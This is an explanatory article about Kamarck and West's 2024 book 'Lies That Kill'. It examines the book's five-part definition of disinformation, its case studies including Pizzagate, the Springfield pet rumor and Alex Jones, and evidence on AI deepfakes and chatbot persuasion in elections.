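# "Lies That Kill": Elaine Kamarck and Darrell West's guide to disinformation

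## What is "Lies That Kill", and how was it received?

*Lies That Kill: A Citizen's Guide to Disinformation* (2024) is a short book by Elaine Kamarck and Darrell West, two political scientists at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, D.C. It is about disinformation, which roughly means false stories that organized groups spread on purpose and that end in harm. Kamarck and West argue that such stories now appear in many areas of American public life, that cheap digital technology and political polarization help them spread, and that the networks behind them often make money. In the Brookings podcast episode *How do artificial intelligence and disinformation impact elections?* (2024), West called it "an optimistic book" because it recommends a number of policies that could help.

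Brookings Institution Press released the book with co-publisher Rowman & Littlefield on September 3, 2024, nine weeks before the U.S. presidential election. The hardback has 176 pages. Kamarck is a senior fellow in Governance Studies at Brookings and the founding director of its Center for Effective Public Management. She also lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, and her earlier books deal mostly with presidential nominations and how government works. West is a senior fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation and holds the Douglas Dillon Chair in Governmental Studies. He has written more than a dozen books, including *Turning Point* (2020), a book on artificial intelligence policy written with John R. Allen.

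Kamarck and West wrote for general readers rather than experts in algorithms. At the launch on September 18, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation* (2024), Kamarck explained that she wanted people who see something outrageous online to ask whether it is true before forwarding it, even when it concerns a politician they dislike.

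The book has eight chapters. The first, "Anatomy of a Smear", explains the basics of how disinformation works and opens with Pizzagate, the 2016 rumor that leading Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. The next six chapters each cover one field: election integrity, climate change, public health, race relations, war, and government (in a chapter titled "Impeding the Ability to Govern"). The last chapter discusses what citizens and policymakers can do. Each chapter starts with a case study and has its own endnotes.

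### The five-part definition

Kamarck and West define disinformation on page 8 as material that is "false", "organized", "intentional and malicious", "harmful" and "fast". Their talks about the book help explain each term.

A claim must be false to count as disinformation, but falsity alone is not enough. Kamarck reminded the launch audience that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people wiped down their groceries because they believed the virus spread by touch. The belief was wrong and officials corrected course, but nobody had set out to deceive anyone.

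*Organized* means that a network spreads the story. West listed digital platforms, media outlets and nonprofits that pass a story from one level to the next, and contrasted this with a "spontaneous grassroots uprising". Kamarck said the stories that take hold tend to have organized actors behind them, whereas many people used to picture a 19-year-old posting nonsense from his mother's basement.

*Intentional and malicious* requires that the people spreading the story intend both to spread a falsehood and to do harm. The two intentions usually go together, but not always.

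The book's title comes from the idea that disinformation is *harmful*. *Disinformation in the Digital Age*, from the University of Maryland School of Public Policy, reports a talk in which Kamarck said that "people can die" when disinformation stirs up hatred. Disinformation can also do harm that isn't physical. West's main worry on the podcast was that it destroys the trust and common facts people need to bargain and compromise.

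*Fast* refers to circulation. West said someone can make a fake video in minutes, post it, and let bots (automated accounts) promote it to millions of people, while fact checkers fall further behind. Unlike the other four conditions, this fifth one describes how material spreads, not what it is or why anyone made it. Read strictly, it would also exclude some of the book's own examples, since West said the book includes companies that spread falsehoods about smoking and climate change "over a period of years". It seems more sensible to read "fast" as a description of how disinformation usually travels now.

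Many researchers use a shorter definition from Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. MediaWell's research review *Defining Disinformation* reports that they define disinformation as false information that someone deliberately creates to harm a person, group, organization or country. Kamarck and West add organization, speed and actual harm to falsity and intent to harm, so their category is narrower if all five conditions must hold. It would then exclude a lone liar and a well-funded campaign that nobody believed.

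Misinformation, by contrast, is false material from someone who believes it or at least doesn't intend to deceive. Disinformation often becomes misinformation because, as Kamarck said at Maryland, people repeat exaggerated claims without checking them. Misinformation can also become disinformation. In 2024 a rumor spread that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating their neighbors' pets. According to West, it began with an almost random comment from a woman who never intended what followed and was later embarrassed by it. Organized networks then saw a chance to push an anti-immigrant message and spread much the same claim as disinformation.

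West said that many people now share material they *know* to be false, because embarrassing the other side feels like a higher calling. They form a third group, neither honest dupes nor a network, though they could be counted as the last link in someone else's network.

### Three hard cases

Speakers and audience members at Kamarck and West's events in autumn 2024 raised cases that fit the five conditions less easily than Pizzagate does. The table gives one interpretation of each case, based on what the speakers said.

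| Case | False | Organized | Intentional and malicious | Harmful | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian satire reprinted abroad as fact | Meets | No sign of it | Fails, if the editors believed it | Not shown | Not shown |
| Click farms with no political motive | Meets in part | Meets | Intentional, but not plainly malicious | Depends on the story | Meets |
| Claim that charter schools hurt traditional schools | Disputed | Meets in part | Not shown | Disputed | Fails |

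Kamarck told the first story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Virtual Public Forum on Election 2024* (2024). An Austrian woman at an earlier talk had described a magazine that everyone in Austria knows to be satire. In the past couple of years, newspapers and magazines in France, Portugal and Germany had begun to run its stories as fact. The satirists wrote fiction for readers who understood it as fiction, so they don't meet the definition's requirement of intent. The foreign editors published falsehoods, but if they missed the joke, those falsehoods were misinformation. Only an outlet that knew the source and hid it would come close to the definition, and even then someone would have to show that it acted with malice.

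Kamarck suggested starting with the consequences in such gray areas. If they are serious, the story needs investigating, but if they amount to hurt feelings, she was not sure there was a crime. Unlike the test on page 8, this one considers only harm, not intent, so it would also cover a satirist whose joke set off a riot in another country. It may be a workable way to decide which stories deserve attention first, but it cannot separate disinformation from a joke that went wrong. Legislators have tended to protect jokes. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation, said on the Brookings Institution podcast that draft laws exempt satire and humor, and she worried that this exemption also protects polarizing political memes.

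Kat Duffy, a digital policy specialist who spoke alongside Kamarck at the Council on Foreign Relations event, brought up the click farms. She called them content farms and said they operate on the border of Thailand and Myanmar, in Malaysia, in Latin America and in Africa. Their operators produce more of whatever draws the most clicks, to earn advertising revenue. Only some of the output is false, and Duffy stressed that politics has nothing to do with it.

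The problem here is the word "malicious". A farm operator who invents a miracle cure wants money and is indifferent to what happens to the reader. If malice means a wish to do harm, the invented cure is not disinformation, however many people it injures. That would be awkward for Kamarck and West, who put so much stress on profit as a motive. The cure does count as disinformation if malice includes indifference to foreseeable harm. This looser reading suits the rest of the book better, although it moves the definition some way from the everyday sense of "malicious".

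The charter-school case is harder still. Charter schools are publicly funded but run independently of the ordinary district system. At the launch, an audience member who works on school choice said that people on the left accuse charter schools of taking money from traditional schools and harming them, and that no state offers any evidence for this. West replied that polarization makes people want to believe nasty things about their opponents. Kamarck agreed that people pick the information they want to hear, but neither said whether the accusation was false.

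The claim has two parts: that money leaves a district when pupils do, and that the pupils who stay behind are worse off. The first depends on funding rules and the second on which outcomes one measures. Advocacy groups organize around the claim, as they do around most policy claims, but many of the people who repeat it presumably believe it. The argument is also long-running, not a sudden rumor. Each side accuses the other of harm. The questioner thought that low-income children lose a choice of school, and opponents of charters think that other children lose money. The other four conditions are of little use until someone settles whether the claim is false.

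The same thing happened a little later at the Brookings Institution launch, when another listener accepted Kamarck and West's view of COVID-19 vaccines but said the real disinformation was the denial that the virus came from a laboratory. West passed the microphone to the next person. On the podcast, he acknowledged the difficulty, calling disinformation "a contested space" in which one person's lie is another's sincere belief. The definition works well when a claim is easy to check, as with a pizzeria that turns out to have no basement, but it helps much less when informed people disagree about the evidence.

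### Reviews and endorsements

The most favorable reviews came from Library Journal and Booklist, two magazines that advise libraries on what to buy. Both gave the book a starred review, which marks titles they especially recommend. In Library Journal, two months before publication, Edwin Burgess (2024) called it "a simple but effective manual", thought the action plans in the final chapter feasible, and recommended it for community activists and students. He also described it as a resource about "misinformation", a term that Kamarck and West's definition is supposed to keep separate from disinformation. The Booklist reviewer wrote that the title is in many instances no exaggeration, since people who believed false stories have threatened or attacked public figures, and judged the book "invaluable" for everyone. Both reviews are short, and neither reviewer tests the book's evidence.

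Jacket endorsements deserve less weight because publishers print only favorable ones. The book had three, from Al Gore, the former vice president; Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator; and Steven Livingston of George Washington University. Livingston's was the most specific, singling out the book's account of the motives and organizational roots of disinformation, including the role of greed. Gore had employed Kamarck as his senior policy adviser from 1993 to 1997 and again during his 2000 presidential campaign, according to the Brookings Institution's *Elaine Kamarck* profile.

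Readers with no connection to Kamarck or West liked the book, with reservations. An academic librarian who reviewed it on a personal blog gave it four out of five, praised its clear organization and lack of jargon, and ordered a copy for the library. The librarian found some of the remedies too optimistic and objected to real-name registration for social media accounts on privacy and security grounds. Two people who read advance copies through NetGalley, a service for reviewers, gave it 4 and 4.5 stars. Both found it informative and accessible but wanted more depth in places, an understandable complaint about a book that covers six large fields in under 200 pages.

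West also gave an interview about the book on publication day, in the Politico technology podcast episode *How to avoid the election disinformation trap* (2024). No scholarly journal appears to have reviewed *Lies That Kill* as of late 2026, so the published assessments come from people who judged whether the book was readable and useful, not from disinformation researchers.

### The question of partisan balance

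Kamarck and West present disinformation as a problem on every side of politics. The publisher's description places disinformation networks "across the political spectrum", and West told the launch audience that he and Kamarck had tried to be evenhanded and had not looked only at conservative sources.

He was replying to Scott Campbell of the Campbell Family Foundation in Chicago, who had called Brookings "sort of a left wing institution". West gave the example of the yoga community, where he said many people prefer holistic medicine and distrust large drug companies, and so share some views with the anti-vaccine movement. Some very liberal groups of this kind had promoted herbal remedies on their websites. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the U.S. medicines regulator, identified these remedies as fake and took enforcement action against sites selling them.

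The example does show the authors looking beyond the right. But it fits their own definition of disinformation poorly, because people who sell herbs they believe in are not spreading falsehoods intentionally, let alone maliciously. Many of those sites were probably spreading misinformation instead. West's reply also didn't address Campbell's main complaint. Campbell suspected that an institution like Brookings is too ready to believe public health agencies, which he thought industry might have captured. He had not asked which party the authors blame more often. Kamarck had partly answered him in response to an earlier question, when she said that officials make mistakes with a brand-new disease and that Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had done as well as anyone could expect, but this would hardly have reassured a listener with Campbell's doubts.

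The Booklist review is more telling because it comes from an admirer, who wrote that the book traces disinformation to conservative Republicans, to foreign agents and, "to a much lesser degree", to left-wing Democrats. This imbalance does not prove bias, since an honest search would find more organized falsehood on the right if more of it came from there in those years. But case studies cannot establish the proportion, because Kamarck and West chose the cases.

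Kamarck and West's politics will make some readers suspicious of their choice of stories. Kamarck has sat on the Democratic National Committee since 1997, though two of the ten nominating conventions she has taken part in were Republican. West's previous book, according to the Brookings Institution's *Darrell M. West* profile, was *Power Politics: Trump and the Assault on American Democracy* (2022). Their politics don't make any story in *Lies That Kill* less false, but they do mean that the book is better evidence that disinformation exists on both sides than of how much each side produces.

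## How does the book say false stories spread, and who profits?

Kamarck and West give four main reasons disinformation spreads. Polarization makes people willing to believe almost anything about the other side. Organized networks invent false stories or find and pass on existing ones. Cheap technology, such as generative AI and bots, helps these stories spread faster. The stories also make money, which gives the people behind them a reason to continue.

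At the Brookings Institution launch, West called profit and organized networks the "two distinctive parts" of the book, and said nothing in the research had surprised him more than how profitable disinformation is. Kamarck called polarization a chicken-and-egg problem, because polarized people choose to believe stories that polarize them further.

Kamarck and West write that people with extreme views and a deep suspicion of experts and traditional media are the most likely to be influenced by false narratives and to pass them on to friends (p. 8, quoted by the book blog The Itinerant Librarian).

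In their talks, Kamarck and West supported this account mostly with case studies. They used Pizzagate and the Springfield pet rumor to illustrate how false stories spread. To show how people profit from them, they relied mainly on the examples of the Ku Klux Klan and Alex Jones.

### Pizzagate

Russian hackers stole the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in October 2016. (West dated the leak to the summer, when WikiLeaks had published a different set of Democratic Party emails.) While official Washington searched the emails for insider dealing, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board that West described as right-wing, looked for something more personal. They noticed repeated mentions of cheese pizza, and someone claimed that the phrase was code for child pornography because the initials were the same. Comet Ping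 Pong, a Washington pizzeria, seemed to fit because "Comet Pizza" also shortens to CP. The theory grew into a story about abused children in the restaurant's basement.

In December, Edgar Welch, a young father from North Carolina, drove to Washington with a rifle and a handgun to rescue children he believed were being held in a restaurant's basement. He fired shots inside the restaurant but hurt nobody, and he found no children and no basement. Kamarck called Welch well-meaning and said he thought he was doing something great for humanity.

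It is less clear how Pizzagate got from a message board to North Carolina. West said the book draws on research tracing the rumor back to 4chan, and Kamarck said much material of this kind is "pushed out in a systematic way", but in their talks neither named the network that spread it. They described the origin in most detail, and it looks like strangers misreading someone's emails together. Some may have believed the theory, and others may have been joking. If Kamarck and West's account is right, the organized part must have come later, when other people picked the story up.

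Kamarck admitted that she laughed when she first heard about Pizzagate. She thought Clinton couldn't have run a criminal enterprise unnoticed, because reporters had followed her for 25 years and covered even her changes of hairstyle. This is a good argument for people who trust reporters to find a scandal, but it would be less convincing to the readers described on page 8, who distrust traditional media and could easily conclude that reporters were covering for Clinton.

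### The Springfield pet rumor

Kamarck gave a much fuller chronology of the Springfield rumor at the Council on Foreign Relations event on October 2, 2024, about three weeks after Donald Trump repeated the claim in a presidential debate. The dates and follower counts in the table are hers.

| Date in 2024 | Who | Followers | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Local Facebook groups | Not given | Posted pictures of children chasing geese and ducks; rumors followed that Haitians were eating missing birds |
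| August | Blood Tribe, a neo-Nazi group | Not given | Posted rumors on Telegram and Gab, and marched in Springfield on August 10 |
| September 5 | @buckeyegirrl, a Trump supporter | 2,000 | Posted the story on X |
| September 6 | End Wokeness, an X account | 3 million | Picked the story up |
| September 7 | Ian Miles Cheong, a commentator | "Millions" | Posted a photo of police arresting a woman with a dead cat |
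| September 9 | Tyler Oliveira | Not given | Began posting interviews about missing cats and dogs |
| September 9 | J.D. Vance, Republican vice-presidential candidate | Not given | Repeated the claim on X |
| September 10 | Donald Trump | Not given | Repeated it in the televised debate |

A resident also told the city commission that migrants were eating ducks in the park. In later versions of the story, the ducks and geese became cats and dogs. The photo of the arrest came from Canton, another Ohio city, and the woman in it was not Haitian. End Wokeness used a picture of a man holding a bird, though nobody had confirmed who or where he was. By the time Kamarck spoke, Springfield had received 33 bomb threats, officials had evacuated public buildings, and state police were in all the schools.

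The story went from an account with 2,000 followers to one with 3 million in a single day, though follower counts are only a rough guide to how many people see a post. That took one large account, not a coordinated network. Vance and Trump then repeated the story to a national television audience. Bots and ranking algorithms may have helped in between, but in Kamarck's chronology the audience grew most when a few prominent people repeated what they had seen.

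West said the rumor became disinformation when organized networks took up a woman's offhand remark. Kamarck's account starts earlier, with neo-Nazis spreading the rumor weeks before the September 5 post. If her dates are right, an organized group was promoting the story by August, and neo-Nazis marching through a town with many Haitian residents presumably meant them harm.

But the book's definition also requires an intention to spread a falsehood, and people who hate Haitians may sincerely believe a rumor about them. The clearest sign of deliberate deceit comes at the end, when, according to Kamarck, Vance acknowledged that the claims were false but thought they were worth repeating to keep people talking about immigration. If that is a fair paraphrase, the story met all five conditions only around the time it reached its largest audience. For most of the summer, Kamarck's chronology shows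 different people passing on a rumor for different reasons, although she called the whole episode "classic disinformation".

Both cases suggest that networks matter more for choosing stories than for inventing them, since neither rumor needed an organization to start it. Kamarck and West didn't identify anyone who made money from either rumor, so the claim about profit needs support from other examples.

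### The Klan as a business

Kamarck and West write that practitioners of disinformation "find it easy to make money" from subscriptions, advertising and merchandise, and that some sites make millions (pp. 135-136). West said at the book's launch that people like to wear their false beliefs on T-shirts and hats.

His historical example was the Ku Klux Klan, the white supremacist organization, which he said raised $25 million in 1924. He credited the figure to financial records obtained by the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt. Members paid $10 to join, $5 a year in dues, $6.50 for a robe and hood, and a $1.80 "imperial tax" to the national headquarters. They were not allowed to sew their own robes. The Klan also sold life insurance, dry cleaning, Bibles, helmets and swords. (In the uncorrected transcript West dates the fees to the 1960s, evidently a slip for the 1920s.)

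The numbers are at least consistent with one another. A new member who paid all four charges would have spent $23.30 in the first year, so $25 million would require a little over a million such members. Historians usually put Klan membership in the mid-1920s in the millions, and older members still owed annual dues. West's conversion to "over $300 million today" is, if anything, too low. Consumer prices rose about eighteenfold between 1924 and 2024, so the sum would be roughly $450 million. His figure fits prices around 2011, so he may have taken it from the economists' paper without updating it.

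The paper's findings about politics fit the book's argument less well. In *Hatred and Profits*, Fryer and Levitt (2012) combined Klan archives with census data and found little evidence that the 1920s Klan affected vote totals or where Black and foreign-born people lived. In some cities, its members were better educated than the typical American and more likely to hold professional jobs. Fryer and Levitt concluded that the Klan of that decade is best described as a social organization rather than a terrorist one.

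This supports West's point that hatred could be a lucrative business, but it fits less well with his claim that the goal of disinformation is to achieve political objectives by changing how people see events. The organization had an enormous income but, on the measures Fryer and Levitt used, not much political effect, so profit is not evidence of influence. Those measures, vote totals and residential moves, do not capture fear or violence, and one organization from the 1920s cannot settle how much online networks matter now.

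The Klan is also an imperfect example of *disinformation* for profit. Racist falsehoods were surely part of its appeal, but its income came from dues and robes, which members paid for in order to belong.

### Alex Jones

Jones is a better example because he sold things directly to an audience that came for his claims. He founded Infowars, a website and talk show, and told his audience that the 2012 massacre of 20 first graders and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut was staged. He called the grieving families "crisis actors" in a plot to bring in stricter gun control. His followers sent relatives death and rape threats and harassed some of them in person. Jones later conceded under oath that the shooting had happened.

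At the launch, Kamarck said that Jones had been working in "relative obscurity" until Sandy Hook. This seems to be wrong, although the shooting did make him notorious. According to the Associated Press' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026), his company had two employees in 2004 and more than 60 by 2010, two years before the shooting. By then Jones had claimed that the U.S. government was behind the September 11 attacks, or had failed to stop them.

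The families' lawsuits made information about Jones's finances public. In August 2022, the economist Bernard Pettingill testified to a Texas jury as an expert witness for two of the parents. Hot Air's *Alex Jones has how much money* (2022) quotes testimony that Infowars averaged $53.2 million a year in revenue from September 2015 to December 2018. The Washington Examiner's *Alex Jones moved money into shell company after being held liable* gives a figure of $64 million for 2021. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported from the same hearing that Jones withdrew $62 million for himself that year. Pettingill estimated that Jones and his companies were together worth between $135 million and $270 million.

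These are estimates from a witness for the side that wanted a large award. Pettingill warned that there were many unknowns, according to NEPM's *Texas jury hears testimony on wealth of Alex Jones and his companies* (2022), and he did not have Jones's tax returns. Revenue also overstates profit, since supplements, studios and staff cost money. But the order of magnitude is probably right, because the company's own figure is similar. It says it took in more than $50 million a year at its peak and had 10 million visitors a month, according to Collins (2026) in *The Onion's new parody of Alex Jones' Infowars starts with $100,000*.

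None of this shows how much Jones earned from the Sandy Hook lie itself. He sold dietary supplements, clothing and survival gear to people who came for many different conspiracy theories. He also promoted Pizzagate, for which he apologized in 2017, so the book's examples of spread and of profit have at least one person in common. Kamarck's description at the University of Maryland School of Public Policy, that he made millions "all while pushing lies", was about right.

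The lawsuits produced huge judgments but, so far, no payment. Appeals reduced the Connecticut total from more than $1.4 billion to $1.25 billion, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's case in 2025. The Texas jury awarded two parents, Neil Heslin and Scarlett Lewis, close to $50 million, which a state appeals court cut to about $6 million on August 21, 2026. The judges kept more than $4.1 million in compensation but reduced over $45 million in punitive damages to $1.5 million, because Texas law caps them at $750,000 for each plaintiff (Vertuno, 2026, *Court cuts $50M judgment against Alex Jones*). The finding of defamation stands in both states.

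As of late August 2026, the Sandy Hook families had collected nothing from Alex Jones, who filed for bankruptcy in 2022 and has appealed at every stage. In January, a bankruptcy judge allowed a trustee to transfer nearly $4 million to a receiver acting for the families' benefit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alex Jones Trustee Approved to Transfer $4 Million to Receiver* (2026). But appeals courts have stopped the receiver from taking over Infowars and leasing its name to The Onion, a satirical news site, and the Texas Supreme Court refused to lift those orders, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal*. In July, The Onion promised the families $100,000 from its own parody merchandise.

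Jones has lost his company, and he took Infowars, his best-known platform, off the air in April 2026. He still broadcasts on other sites, and the Associated Press reports that his merchandise brings in millions of dollars a year. Chris Mattei, a lawyer for nine of the families, says they will claim every dime he ever makes, and they may eventually succeed.

### Other people who profit

A celebrity who sells supplements on a large scale is an unusual case. The book's claim that "some" sites make millions could be true even if most people who spread false stories earn little or nothing. One company's accounts cannot show how common such profits are.

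Kat Duffy's description of click farms, given at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests a different kind of business in which the platforms also have a stake. Once a farm attracts enough clicks, it may bring the platform advertising revenue, and it gains the standing of an established creator, which makes it harder to remove. Duffy called the wider system an attention economy.

Another group sells disinformation as a service. Shannon Raj Singh, a former human rights counsel for Twitter, called this industry "the elephant in the room" at the same event and asked Kamarck to say more about it. Kamarck replied that such people should be sued and prosecuted, but didn't say who hires them or what they earn.

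### Do the lies kill?

In the cases that Kamarck and West discussed most often that autumn, nobody died because of the lie. Welch hurt no one. Kamarck described threats and evacuations in Springfield, but no deaths. The Sandy Hook families suffered terribly from Jones's claims, but he made those claims after the killings. These examples show that false stories can lead to violence or come close to it, which is serious but weaker than the title's claim that lies kill.

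Kamarck made her most direct claim about deaths in a talk at the University of Maryland School of Public Policy. "About 10,000 people died from taking hydroxychloroquine," she said, referring to a malaria drug that many people promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. The book may not repeat this claim.

The university's account of the talk gives no source for the number. It may come from a January 2024 paper by Alexiane Pradelle and colleagues in *Biomedicine & Pharmacotherapy*. They estimated that the drug was linked to about 17,000 deaths among hospital patients in six countries during the first wave of the pandemic, including roughly 12,700 in the United States. They calculated these deaths rather than counting them individually, using the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital, the share who received the drug, the usual death rate and an 11% increase in the risk of death, taken from a pooled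 analysis of clinical trials.

The journal retracted the paper in August 2024. It judged the Belgian data unreliable and rejected the paper's assumption that all patients had received the same drug treatment. Kamarck spoke at Maryland after the September debate, so if this paper was her source, the journal had already retracted it. The retraction leaves the figure of 10,000 without good support, though it doesn't show that the drug was harmless.

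Even a sound estimate of this kind would not measure deaths from disinformation. The estimate covered hospital patients whose doctors prescribed the drug, many of them in good faith, when there was little evidence for or against it. In the book's terms, that is misinformation at most. A seller who marketed the drug knowing it didn't work would be much closer to spreading disinformation, but the estimate didn't include such sellers' customers.

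Vaccine refusal is probably a stronger basis for the title, because a false story can kill someone just by persuading them to turn down a vaccine. Kamarck told the launch audience that Black Americans were at first very resistant to COVID-19 vaccines, that preachers and other local leaders helped change this, and that "many lives were saved" as vaccination rates caught up with those of white Americans. But some of the early reluctance surely had causes other than organized lies, and anyone counting the deaths caused by disinformation would have to separate those causes.

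### Structural causes or deliberate deceivers?

Arjen van Dalen (2025), in *Lee McIntyre, On Disinformation*, divides researchers roughly into two camps. One attributes disinformation mainly to structural developments that make people receptive to it, especially political polarization, social inequality and isolation. The other mainly blames malicious actors who deliberately deceive their audiences.

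McIntyre's book, a short call to action published in 2023, belongs firmly to the second camp. Kamarck and West are harder to place. Polarization is one of their four causes, and at the Council on Foreign Relations Kamarck warmly endorsed Duffy's view that the problem is sociological rather than technological. But the two parts that West called distinctive, networks and profit, both concern the deceivers. So does their definition, which requires disinformation to be organized and intentional. It excludes false beliefs that spread through isolation or distrust without anyone planning it.

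Some of van Dalen's criticisms of McIntyre therefore apply here too. Van Dalen wanted stronger evidence that the campaigns were as carefully orchestrated as McIntyre claimed, and more about the structural reasons people might believe or spread falsehoods. Kamarck and West's talks leave a similar gap in the middle of their account of Pizzagate. Their emphasis on organization is also less distinctive than West suggested, because McIntyre had already described how interest groups and partisan media amplify denial, and had traced their methods to the tobacco companies of the 1950s.

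One way to compare the two explanations is to look at what happens when a deceiver loses access to an audience. Facebook and Twitter removed Infowars in 2018. Mediaite's *Despite Alex Jones's Claims, InfoWars Made More Income After Being Deplatformed* (2022) reports Pettingill's testimony that the company made more money afterwards. This suggests that many of Jones's customers would seek him out elsewhere, as the structural camp would expect. But the pandemic and disputed election in the following years may also have increased income for a business that sold supplements and promoted suspicion.

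Polarization alone doesn't seem to explain why the Springfield rumor spread. The rumor circulated locally from June and became national news within five days in September, after accounts with millions of followers took it up. Americans were almost as polarized in June. The approaching election may have made the story more useful, but people with large audiences still had to be willing to repeat it.

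## What does the book say about AI and algorithms, and has it held up?

Kamarck and West argue that AI makes disinformation cheaper and faster to produce, and that bots and ranking algorithms spread it to people already willing to believe it because of polarization. They were right about production, since fakes are far more common now than when the book came out. There is much less evidence that fakes change votes. West feared that disinformation could decide the 2024 election, but it remains unproven that it did. Later experiments suggest that AI can be very persuasive in long conversations, but that it is hard to get people to start them.

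### How a fake reaches millions

At the book's Brookings Institution launch, West said that making or distributing a convincing fake used to take a technical background. Generative AI tools now work from templates or prompts (requests in ordinary language), so anyone in the room could use them. The maker can then use bots to promote the fake and buy advertisements so that platforms show it prominently.

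Kamarck said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the more horrifying a story is, the faster bots and algorithms spread it, and that the more people pick it up, the more others do too. Someone runs a bot to push a particular story, whereas a platform's ranking software promotes whatever gets a reaction, even if nobody at the company wants that story to spread.

Fact-checkers and moderators are the last to respond to false stories. West told the Brookings Institution podcast that most large platforms removed blatant falsehoods during the 2020 election, but many had since stopped, and some had cut the staff who did it. False stories about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump stayed up for hours or days.

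On page 42, Kamarck and West present this retreat as a "result of this AI innovation", which they say left a digital space with "less active content moderation, and new tools to spread lies". The new tools are a result of AI, but the weaker moderation probably isn't. West gave a better explanation for it on the podcast, where he said the companies no longer wanted to referee between Republicans and Democrats. Even so, the new tools and the weaker moderation make each other worse.

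One of Kamarck and West's main examples is an image of Kamala Harris in a swimsuit, hugging the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The hug never took place, but West saw the image on his social media feeds and thought it looked completely authentic. It fits their account because it was embarrassing and easy to share. West didn't say how many people saw it, or whether it put off anyone considering voting for Harris.

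In the other example, someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister called Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and they talked for some time. West said the voice was "completely similar". Cardin became suspicious only when the caller asked leading questions, apparently to get him to endorse Ukrainian missile strikes on Russia. According to West, U.S. intelligence agencies believed Russia was behind the call.

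This is good evidence that a deepfake can fool an experienced politician, at least for a while. Cardin realized the call was fake because of what the caller said, not because of any flaw in the deepfake. But the caller targeted only one person and used no bots or ranking software, so the case supports only the first part of the book's account.

### The liar's dividend

Kat Duffy disagreed with Kamarck about the main danger. Asked about technological threats, she replied, "I think the greatest threats are sociological." She accepted that generative AI had made fakes easier, cheaper and faster to produce, though in October 2024 she thought video still lagged behind text, audio and photos. She worried that people felt unsettled by the technology and had not agreed which uses were acceptable.

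One consequence is the liar's dividend, a term Duffy credited to 2018 work by the scholars Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney. If anything can be fake, a guilty person can dismiss genuine evidence. Duffy's example was Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, who blamed AI after reports that he had posted offensive comments on several websites. Duffy thought it far more likely that Robinson had used the same account name for years than that someone had forged posts on different platforms over decades.

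She said people were arguing about whether Robinson had written the posts, when a few years earlier they would have asked what the posts showed about him. He lost the election heavily despite the excuse, although it may have given some supporters a reason to stay with him.

The liar's dividend doesn't depend on any particular fake succeeding, because people only need to know that good fakes exist. Public warnings about fakes can therefore add to the problem. West told the launch audience that it would be "almost impossible" for people to tell fake from real, and a listener who believes that has less reason to trust a genuine recording.

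Duffy also worried that people would lose faith in elections. She cited a poll by the advocacy group Issue One in which only 37% of Americans said they would trust the 2024 result a lot, whoever won. She saw no evidence that the election would be less secure than earlier ones, but she thought reports about deepfakes, foreign influence and cyberattacks could add to the distrust even if none of these threats changed a vote.

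### Did disinformation decide the 2024 election?

At the launch, West warned that the election might come down to "20,000 votes in a handful of particular states". He was thinking of the 5 to 10% of voters who were still undecided. Kamarck said at the Council on Foreign Relations that a couple of thousand people could swing a state in a very tight race.

The 2024 election wasn't that close. Trump won 312 electoral votes to Harris's 226. Her shortest route to the 270 she needed was to win Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which she lost by about 29,000, 80,000 and 120,000 votes, or roughly 230,000 in all, according to the certified results. West's figure fits 2020 better, when Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined.

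Even so, a modest effect could have changed the result. Harris would have won if about 115,000 Trump voters in the right places had chosen her instead, fewer than 1 in 100 voters in each of the three states. The margins make it unlikely that any single fake decided the election, but they can't rule out a combined effect from many false stories. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how many people voted differently because they believed the stories.

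Two days after the election, West wrote in Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024) that polling data "suggest that false claims affected how people saw the candidates", as well as their views on the economy, immigration and crime. He pointed to gaps between public opinion and statistics. For example, voters thought the economy was doing badly although official figures looked good, and they rated Harris poorly on border security although border statistics gave little support to Trump's claims.

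A gap like this has many possible causes. Someone whose groceries cost much more than in 2020 could resent that without having read anything false. West didn't compare people who had seen the false stories with similar people who hadn't. He had been more careful on the podcast four weeks earlier, when he said of the 2016 and 2020 elections that "we don't really have the data or the measurement instruments" to be sure. That caution applied equally to 2024. West's article did also name inflation, border security and cultural issues as reasons for Trump's victory.

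AI's contribution is even harder to find. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) notes that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election". But the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted only $50,000 worth of AI-generated ads in that election cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. That figure excludes free posts such as the Harris image.

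Bots were a larger presence. The Oxford Internet Institute cites estimates that they accounted for at least 5 to 10% of political activity on social media around two recent U.S. elections. It also cites research suggesting that their effect on election results may be limited.

Some of West's own examples, including the Springfield rumor, needed little AI. Another was a Russian video of a supposed Haitian immigrant who claimed to have voted in two Georgia counties. West wrote that the man wasn't Haitian, which suggests the video used an actor rather than AI.

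### Can AI change people's minds?

The best recent experiments show how far AI chatbots can move political opinions under conditions that favor persuasion. They didn't test fake pictures, so they can't show what effect the Harris image had.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The study later appeared in *Science*.

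A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

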